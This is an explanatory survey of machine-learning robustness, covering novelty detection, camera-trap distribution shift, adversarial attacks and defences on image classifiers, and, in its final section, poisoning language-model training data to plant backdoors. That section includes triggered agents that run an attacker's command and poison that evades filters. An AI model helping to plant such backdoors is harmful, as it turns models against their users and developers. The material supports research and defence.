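In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose an explanation of why logits work as well as they do. They suggest that a twig gets a low score because it activates few of the features the network learned for insects, not because the network has recognised anything new about it. In one experiment, images of known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images of novel classes only about 6. In another, they blurred the objects in photographs to find which features depended on the object and which on the background. Weaker activation of the features that normally indicate a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty scores.

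If the hypothesis is right, the highest logit should be a better score than the Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features that are irrelevant to the class in question. Dietterich and Guyer compared them by AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random novel one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

| Images | Highest logit | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
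|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 known, 10 novel) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet, easy (1,000 known, 1,000 novel) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard (1,000 known, 1,000 novel) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The hypothesis also implies that a known object will look novel if something hides its familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, so a detector might well reject a mayfly half covered by a leaf. The detector makes the opposite error, missing a novel object, when a familiar object in the same picture produces a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggested finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also expected that small malicious changes to an image could easily hide a novel object, a threat that *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition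 Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines.

Their most useful result for practitioners is that training on extra classes improves the detection of novel ones. When they trained a network on the 10 known classes of CIFAR-100 plus 80 others that were not in the novel test set, and used only the 10 known logits for detection, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. For the stream survey, this would mean training the classifier to recognize many other animals and kinds of debris, even those that nobody wants to count.

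Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are the hardest to detect. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, because the classifier mistakes such classes for familiar ones with high confidence. A mayfly species the classifier was never taught is therefore harder to detect than a twig, and a biologist would care about it more.

### When detection is possible at all

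A classifier can have low confidence in an image whether or not the image's class is new. Dietterich (2021), in the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists four possible reasons: the image may be ambiguous between two classes, resemble training images with unreliable labels, be of a kind with few training examples, or belong to a class missing from the training data.

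Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confusion has no simple fix. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favours one known label over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that the image came from outside the training distribution. For example, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy. The task did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and when they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

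Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, setting thresholds to accept 95 per cent of known images. On average, the detectors based on confidence or logits accepted more than 60 per cent of the novel images. At those rates, the stream survey would reject 45 known specimens but still count at least 60 of the 100 novel ones.

They also examined the usual remedies:

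- **An "other" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** This trains the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. It improved detection on most benchmarks, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10 per cent.
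- **Selecting the best features.** This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but required examples of the novel images. The best features for one set of novel images were worse than the full set for others.
- **Larger models.** Even DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a model pretrained on images from across the internet, left an error of over 5 per cent because some known and novel images had indistinguishable features. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but they estimated it with a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might separate the images better.

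The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. These scores are unreliable when nobody knows what kind of novelty to expect, but an AUROC of 0.88 is still useful for deciding which specimens an expert should check first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, which fits Dietterich and Guyer's result with the 80 extra classes.

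Fern, Mondal and Dietterich note that no algorithm is theoretically guaranteed to detect novel classes under general assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves several results that explain why. The classifier trains only on images of known classes, so if known and novel images can overlap, no method works in every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that ruling out overlap is still not enough, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries around the known classes.

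Detection becomes possible if there is a gap between known and novel images, with every novel image more than a distance τ from every possible known one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a novel image, and it will reject fewer known ones as the training set grows. If the known images also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They prove similar results without a gap, provided the two kinds of image do not overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly.

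Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable when novel images clearly differ from known ones in both subject and style. Twigs probably meet that condition, but a closely related species of mayfly may not.

### Known species in new places

A classifier can also fail on species it was trained on if the surroundings change. This is a distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it processes in use. Ecologists often encounter it with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera photographs the same background thousands of times, so a model can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model, trained on US images, whose accuracy dropped to 81.8 per cent on Canadian images of the same species.

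*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for studying such shifts. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 images from 323 camera traps and 182 labels, one of which is "empty". The models were trained on images from 243 cameras and tested both on new images from those cameras and on images from 48 others. The main measure is macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its images that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

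| Training method | Macro F1, same cameras | Macro F1, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| Equal weight for each label | 42.2 | 26.2 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 |

With ordinary training, average accuracy fell only from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent, which suggests that rare species account for much of the drop in macro F1. The size of that drop also depends on the cameras, as the same method had a macro F1 of 37.4 on another 32 new cameras.

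Reweighting, the third row, makes every label count equally in training, however few images it has. It lowered the score, possibly because a rare species may appear at only a few cameras, so giving its images more weight also gives more weight to their backgrounds.

Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, applies the minimax objective to groups of training data. Here each camera is a group, and training looks for the network parameters θ that achieve

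min over θ of [ max over groups *g* of the average loss on *g* ]

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to minimise the loss on the worst group does not help a large network on its own. Such a network can fit all its training data perfectly, so its training loss on the worst group is already close to zero. When they also used stronger regularisation or stopped training earlier, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

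Those results probably differ from the iWildCam results because of what the groups cover. *WILDS* also includes a dataset of online comments, in which the group with the lowest accuracy is a minority that appears in the training data. Group DRO raised accuracy on that group from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. The test cameras in iWildCam belong to none of the training groups, so training a model to perform well on the worst training camera doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on a new one.

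CORAL and IRM are designed more directly for new places. CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the averages and covariances of the features. IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier for each camera. On new cameras, only CORAL scored higher than ordinary training, and its 1.8-point lead is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

### What broad pretraining adds

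All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet before they were given camera-trap images. Newer models start from much broader data. BioCLIP 2, for instance, was trained on images and text about living things and can classify more than 800,000 species. It can identify species at a site without training on images from there, by comparing each picture with the names of the species that might live there.

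In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 546 camera traps. Accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90 per cent at 161 traps but between 50 and 80 per cent at 162. These figures are not comparable with those from *WILDS*, because Jeon and colleagues gave the model a list of the species at each site and cropped the pictures around the animals.

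They then trained the model further on each site's past images and tested it on the next period, usually a month. They did this in detail for 20 cameras.

| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 with no further training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary further training on past images | 53.2% |
| Balanced softmax and LoRA, on past images | 82.2% |
| Balanced softmax and LoRA, on images from all periods | 90.4% |

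Ordinary further training made the model worse at all 20 cameras. On average, two species account for about 71 per cent of a camera's images, while the two rarest have only about 49 images, so the model learns to favour the common ones. The mix of species and the background also change from one period to the next. Change over time isn't the only cause, because even when the training data included images from every period, ordinary further training did worse than no further training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

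The recipe that worked combines balanced softmax with LoRA. Balanced softmax multiplies each species' exp(*z*) by its number of training images, but only during training, so the network does not have to learn which species are common. LoRA leaves the original network unchanged and trains a few small matrices added to it, which preserves more of what the network had already learned. Alone, neither gained as much as 1 per cent over ordinary training, but together they gained a lot. The gains were largest where BioCLIP 2 had been weakest; the lowest-scoring of the 20 cameras rose from 55.8 to 82.6 per cent. At five cameras, though, the recipe did worse than no further training.

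An ecologist would like to know in advance whether a site needs further training. Jeon and colleagues tried using the model's average confidence to predict its accuracy at each camera, but the correlation was only moderate and many cameras did not fit the pattern. They also tested whether confidence or image features could predict when an update would help, and neither did much better than guessing. The remaining option is to label some local images and measure the accuracy directly. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes an evaluation of camera-trap software on users' own images. The programs generally recognised a low to moderate share of each species, and most users would still have to review the predictions.

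## Image classifiers under deliberately altered inputs

Camera traps produce difficult pictures by accident, but someone who chooses the input can do more damage with much smaller changes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits two groups with discovering adversarial examples independently. Biggio and colleagues studied them as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues noticed them in image classifiers and named them.

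Most of the research since then uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary network that classified 94.78 per cent of the test images correctly. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network classified none of them correctly. The attack altered only the images given to the trained network, not its training data.

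### Why tiny changes add up

A simple classifier can distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s using the brightness of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It labels the image a 3 if the score is positive and an 8 if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and an image of a 3 has a score of 1.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, but all the changes push in the same direction, so together they lower it by

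784 × 0.0015 = 1.176

The score falls to −0.176 and the classifier outputs "8". Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by √784 × 0.0015 = 0.042, which is 28 times less than the attack does. The advantage of choosing the direction of each pixel's change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so an attacker gains more from it on larger images.

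*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this argument for neural networks. A network has no single list of weights, but its gradient plays a similar part, because it shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise the network's error, or loss *L*. The 2014 paper's fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

altered image = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of *L* with respect to *x*)

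One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images that this method produced, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but a later test counted against it. If a network were linear around an image, the original and altered versions would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The 784-pixel example shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a real network.

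Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, or dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network labels "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence vary in about 3,060. Most of these images look like noise to a person, and they fill so much of the space that almost any picture has one nearby. Across 18 networks, the researchers found that robust accuracy was higher where the confidently labelled images had fewer dimensions. This correlation does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust, and even for the most robust networks, these images had far more dimensions than real photographs.

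### Two ways to measure a change

A perturbation budget needs a unit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general definition of a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Two norms dominate this research. If δ₁, δ₂, … are the changes to an image's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The attacker may change every value, but none by more than the budget.
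- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The attacker may change a few values a lot or many values a little.

The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value if the change is spread evenly, or half the full range if only one value changes. Results for different norms or budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

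### Training on the worst case

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem. With network parameters θ, images *x*, labels *y* and a set *S* of allowed changes, the aim is

min over θ of the average, over (*x*, *y*), of [ max over δ ∈ *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

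The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around a training image.
2. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has exceeded the budget, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered image, and go on to new images.

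Steps 1 to 3 form the inner loop, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), and step 4 is the outer loop. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven inner steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

The inner loop may miss the worst change, so the method does not guarantee robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a few images and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

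Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent against the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty. Training only on one-step attacks takes less computation, but with a large perturbation budget it produced networks with no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained on strong attacks could fail to learn anything useful and give the same answer for every image.

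Adversarial training is also slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the ten-step attack now in common use makes each training step require nine times as much computation.

### How weak tests flattered weak defences

The drop from 56.1 to 45.8 per cent shows how much a robustness score depends on the attack. Many early defences looked good because their inventors had tested them against attacks that were too weak or did not suit the defence. Some defences tried to clean up the image before classifying it, and others tried to detect and reject altered images. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands known attacks but fails when someone tries a stronger or merely better-tuned one. By 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detection methods.

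Gradient masking is a common reason that a defence appears more robust than it is. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values so that a tiny change has no effect on the output. PGD then gets stuck, although images that fool the classifier still exist. An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

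Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with a checklist for evaluating defences. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, researchers should use adaptive attacks, try several different kinds, and check that each attack has run for long enough. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, automates part of this. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

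- two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which aims for particular wrong classes
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradient

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the standard test.

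A standard test makes results comparable, but its attacks do not adapt to a new defence, so a better attack could still lower that defence's score.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how well an ordinary model would do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, by Amini and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5 per cent on clean images, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

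The table gives averages for all the models. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the models lose, first compared with the best ordinary model and then compared with an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against similar |
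|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer architectures and sometimes from extra data. It is still approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead of an exact match for about half of the models. The first comparison matters more to someone choosing a product, who could buy the best ordinary model. Even the ten most robust models for each ℓ∞ budget trail that model by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

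Designers can choose how much accuracy on clean images to give up for robustness. TRADES, a popular training method, combines a loss for errors on clean images with a loss for how much the attack changes the output, and a weight sets the balance between them.

The record has hardly moved since 2024, when the newest models in Bunzel's comparison came out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a model by Bartoldson and colleagues at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and Brau and colleagues still called that model the state of the art in October 2026. Its robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent, slightly below that of Amini and colleagues' model.

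### Would more computing power solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues obtained their result by studying how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss to a formula that, for artificial images of perfect quality, becomes

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only *E* remains.

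The formula indicated that earlier record holders had trained overly large networks on too little data. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59 per cent robust accuracy, beating the previous 267-million-parameter model with the same amount of training computation.

It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The model that reached 73.71 per cent took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, and a more efficient method could considerably reduce the computation needed.

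The ceiling may reflect a fault in the test. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent. For 727 of the images, neither the three people nor GPT-4 could reliably recognise the original object. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the object look like something else. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent.

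The 90 per cent figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. But the study does show that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what a small picture depicts. A classifier would have to label such a picture wrongly to get a perfect score, so Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding these pictures from the test.

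### Certificates from random noise

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, express the relationship between certificates and attacks as

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

where all three use the same norm and budget. An exact check of an ordinary network is possible in principle, but the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Researchers have therefore looked for classifiers that are easier to certify.

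Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one of these. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *p*_A is the probability of the most common class and *p*_B that of the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) ]

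can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

If σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" for 90 per cent of the noisy copies and "dog" for 10 per cent, the gap between the two positions is 2.56, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This works because a slight change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Moving the image a distance *d* changes each position by at most *d*/σ, which is 2*d* here. The positions of "cat" and "dog" can therefore approach each other by at most 4*d*, so they cannot meet before *d* reaches 0.64.

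More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but makes the copies harder to recognise. The program also has to estimate *p*_A from a sample of copies. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as "cat", it can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p*_A is at least 99.3 per cent, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to 1.60. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object that the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per image, and that its guarantee can be wrong, typically for fewer than 0.1 per cent of images. Because the method needs this much computation, most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer.

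### Networks with limited sensitivity

The alternative is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A function has a Lipschitz constant *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* never moves the output by more than *Kd*. For the ℓ2 norm, a classifier's answer is then safe within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × *K*)

If *K* = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.4/1.41 = 0.28. Computing it requires only one run of the network and no sampling.

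A large gap between scores is little evidence of robustness unless *K* is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network the gap was 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with *K* = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. For an ordinary network, this limit is usually too high for the certificate to be useful. Designers therefore often build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so the limit for the whole network is also 1. Training must also separate the class scores, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny changes to the input.

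Keeping the matrices orthogonal is difficult because an ordinary training step makes them lose this property. LipNeXt changes the step so that it moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. It uses an approximation that takes little computation and regularly corrects the small errors that build up. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with a simple operation that shifts some of the features by one position. These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The table shows the share of images that a network classifies correctly and can certify at each ℓ2 radius.

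| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with artificial training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with artificial training images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet, the largest network had a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255. For a version trained for a radius of 1, these figures were 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. An earlier Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 14.2 per cent at that radius. Larger networks therefore help, but most ImageNet pictures still have no useful certificate.

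These radii are small. A distance of 108/255 is 0.42, about a quarter of the 1.74 that an attacker can move an image within the standard ℓ∞ budget. In ℓ∞ terms, a guarantee at this radius holds only if no colour value changes by more than about 2/255. The 55.8 per cent in the table is therefore proven against a much weaker attacker than the one in the 75.28 per cent result.

A certified answer can also be wrong, and the program that issues the certificate may have bugs. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one certifier. It declared a model robust on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the stated radius succeeded. Some programs also underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which makes the radius too large. Hu and colleagues speed up training with low-precision arithmetic, which may also introduce errors.

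### Do real attackers change pixels slightly?

A critic might say that this work addresses the wrong threat. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put a sticker on the sign, but cannot control each pixel value in the car's camera image to within 1/255. The attacker also does not have to keep the change invisible.

Visible changes to an image can fool classifiers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on images altered with semi-transparent geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and other changes. They set no limit on how much an image could be changed, and the attacks used no knowledge of the models' internals. Six people identified more than 93 per cent of the patterned images at every level of opacity, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply even with faint patterns.

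Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure a car's safety from stickers, but it is relevant to attackers who control every pixel. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a website can alter the file freely, and wants people to recognise the picture while the automatic filter misses it. Small changes are among those this attacker can make, so a filter that fails against them also fails against the attacker. A filter that passes the test may still fail against other changes.

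Limiting attackers to small changes also gives researchers an exactly defined problem, which no one has solved in over a decade. Salvatore and colleagues regard it as preparation for the harder task of making AI systems behave as people intend on all possible images and texts.

Defences against visible changes work somewhat differently. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these figures do not fully separate the two effects. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, which had no adversarial training, succeeded 10.3 per cent of the time on average. Training on the attack also helped, but only against similar attacks. Networks that the team trained on images with geometric patterns became more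 resistant to new shapes but not to new colours.

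## Training data that an attacker has tampered with

The defences for image classifiers assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. An attacker who can add to or alter the data can build a failure into the model. This is called data poisoning, and attackers often use it to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does something the attacker chose. Ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor because they seldom contain the trigger.

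Language models are an obvious target because their first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 per cent. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training text was normally 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They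 also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger phrase, was harmless. Anthropic explains that it is easy to measure and appears without further training. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down.

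The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all of them with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. However, the number needed depends on the training settings. In one test it rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

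A likely reason the count matters is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on more of them does nothing to correct what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Attacks without a trigger seem to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text lowers a model's general quality, and found that the loss grows as a power of the corrupted share. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to make models favor a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same share.

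The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, suggests that harder behaviours do need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 200 times as much poison, or 0.1 per cent of the data, it worked on 20 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

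### Why a fixed number is harder to defend against

If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, a bigger dataset gives no protection, and it draws on more sources through which an attacker could insert them. Bigger datasets would protect bigger models if an attack needed a fixed share of the data. At 0.1 per cent, for example, it would take about 7,000 documents of the experiment's average length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest.

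The small number of poisoned documents also makes them very hard to find. At the same average length, the largest model's data would be 155 million documents. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags about 1.5 million documents, of which one in 6,000 is poisoned. The developer could discard them all and lose only about 1 per cent of the data, but nobody could check them by hand. If a weaker filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents, the attacker only has to plant ten times as many.

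Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The attacker's material may also never reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated one route, text that visitors add to other people's web pages, and estimated a 0.13 per cent chance that such text, aimed at a random page, would end up in a training set. Most pages do not accept such text, and the usual quality filters discard most of those that do. But the filters were not designed to detect attacks. They let through 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted text, compared with 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original text.

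### Checking sources and filtering

One defence is to check where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest handling visitors' contributions separately from a page's own text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different times to find added text. They did not test how much poisoned text these measures would stop.

Filters that inspect the text itself work well on crude poison. Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency check and a language model acting as judge each removed every poisoned example from a standard backdoor dataset. For their own, subtler attack, they had a model with instructions to favour a subject write short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that visibly referred to the subject. None of the filters they measured caught more than 6 per cent of these poisoned examples,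 even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop the attack either. However, most of these experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned, a far larger share than most attackers could hope to achieve.

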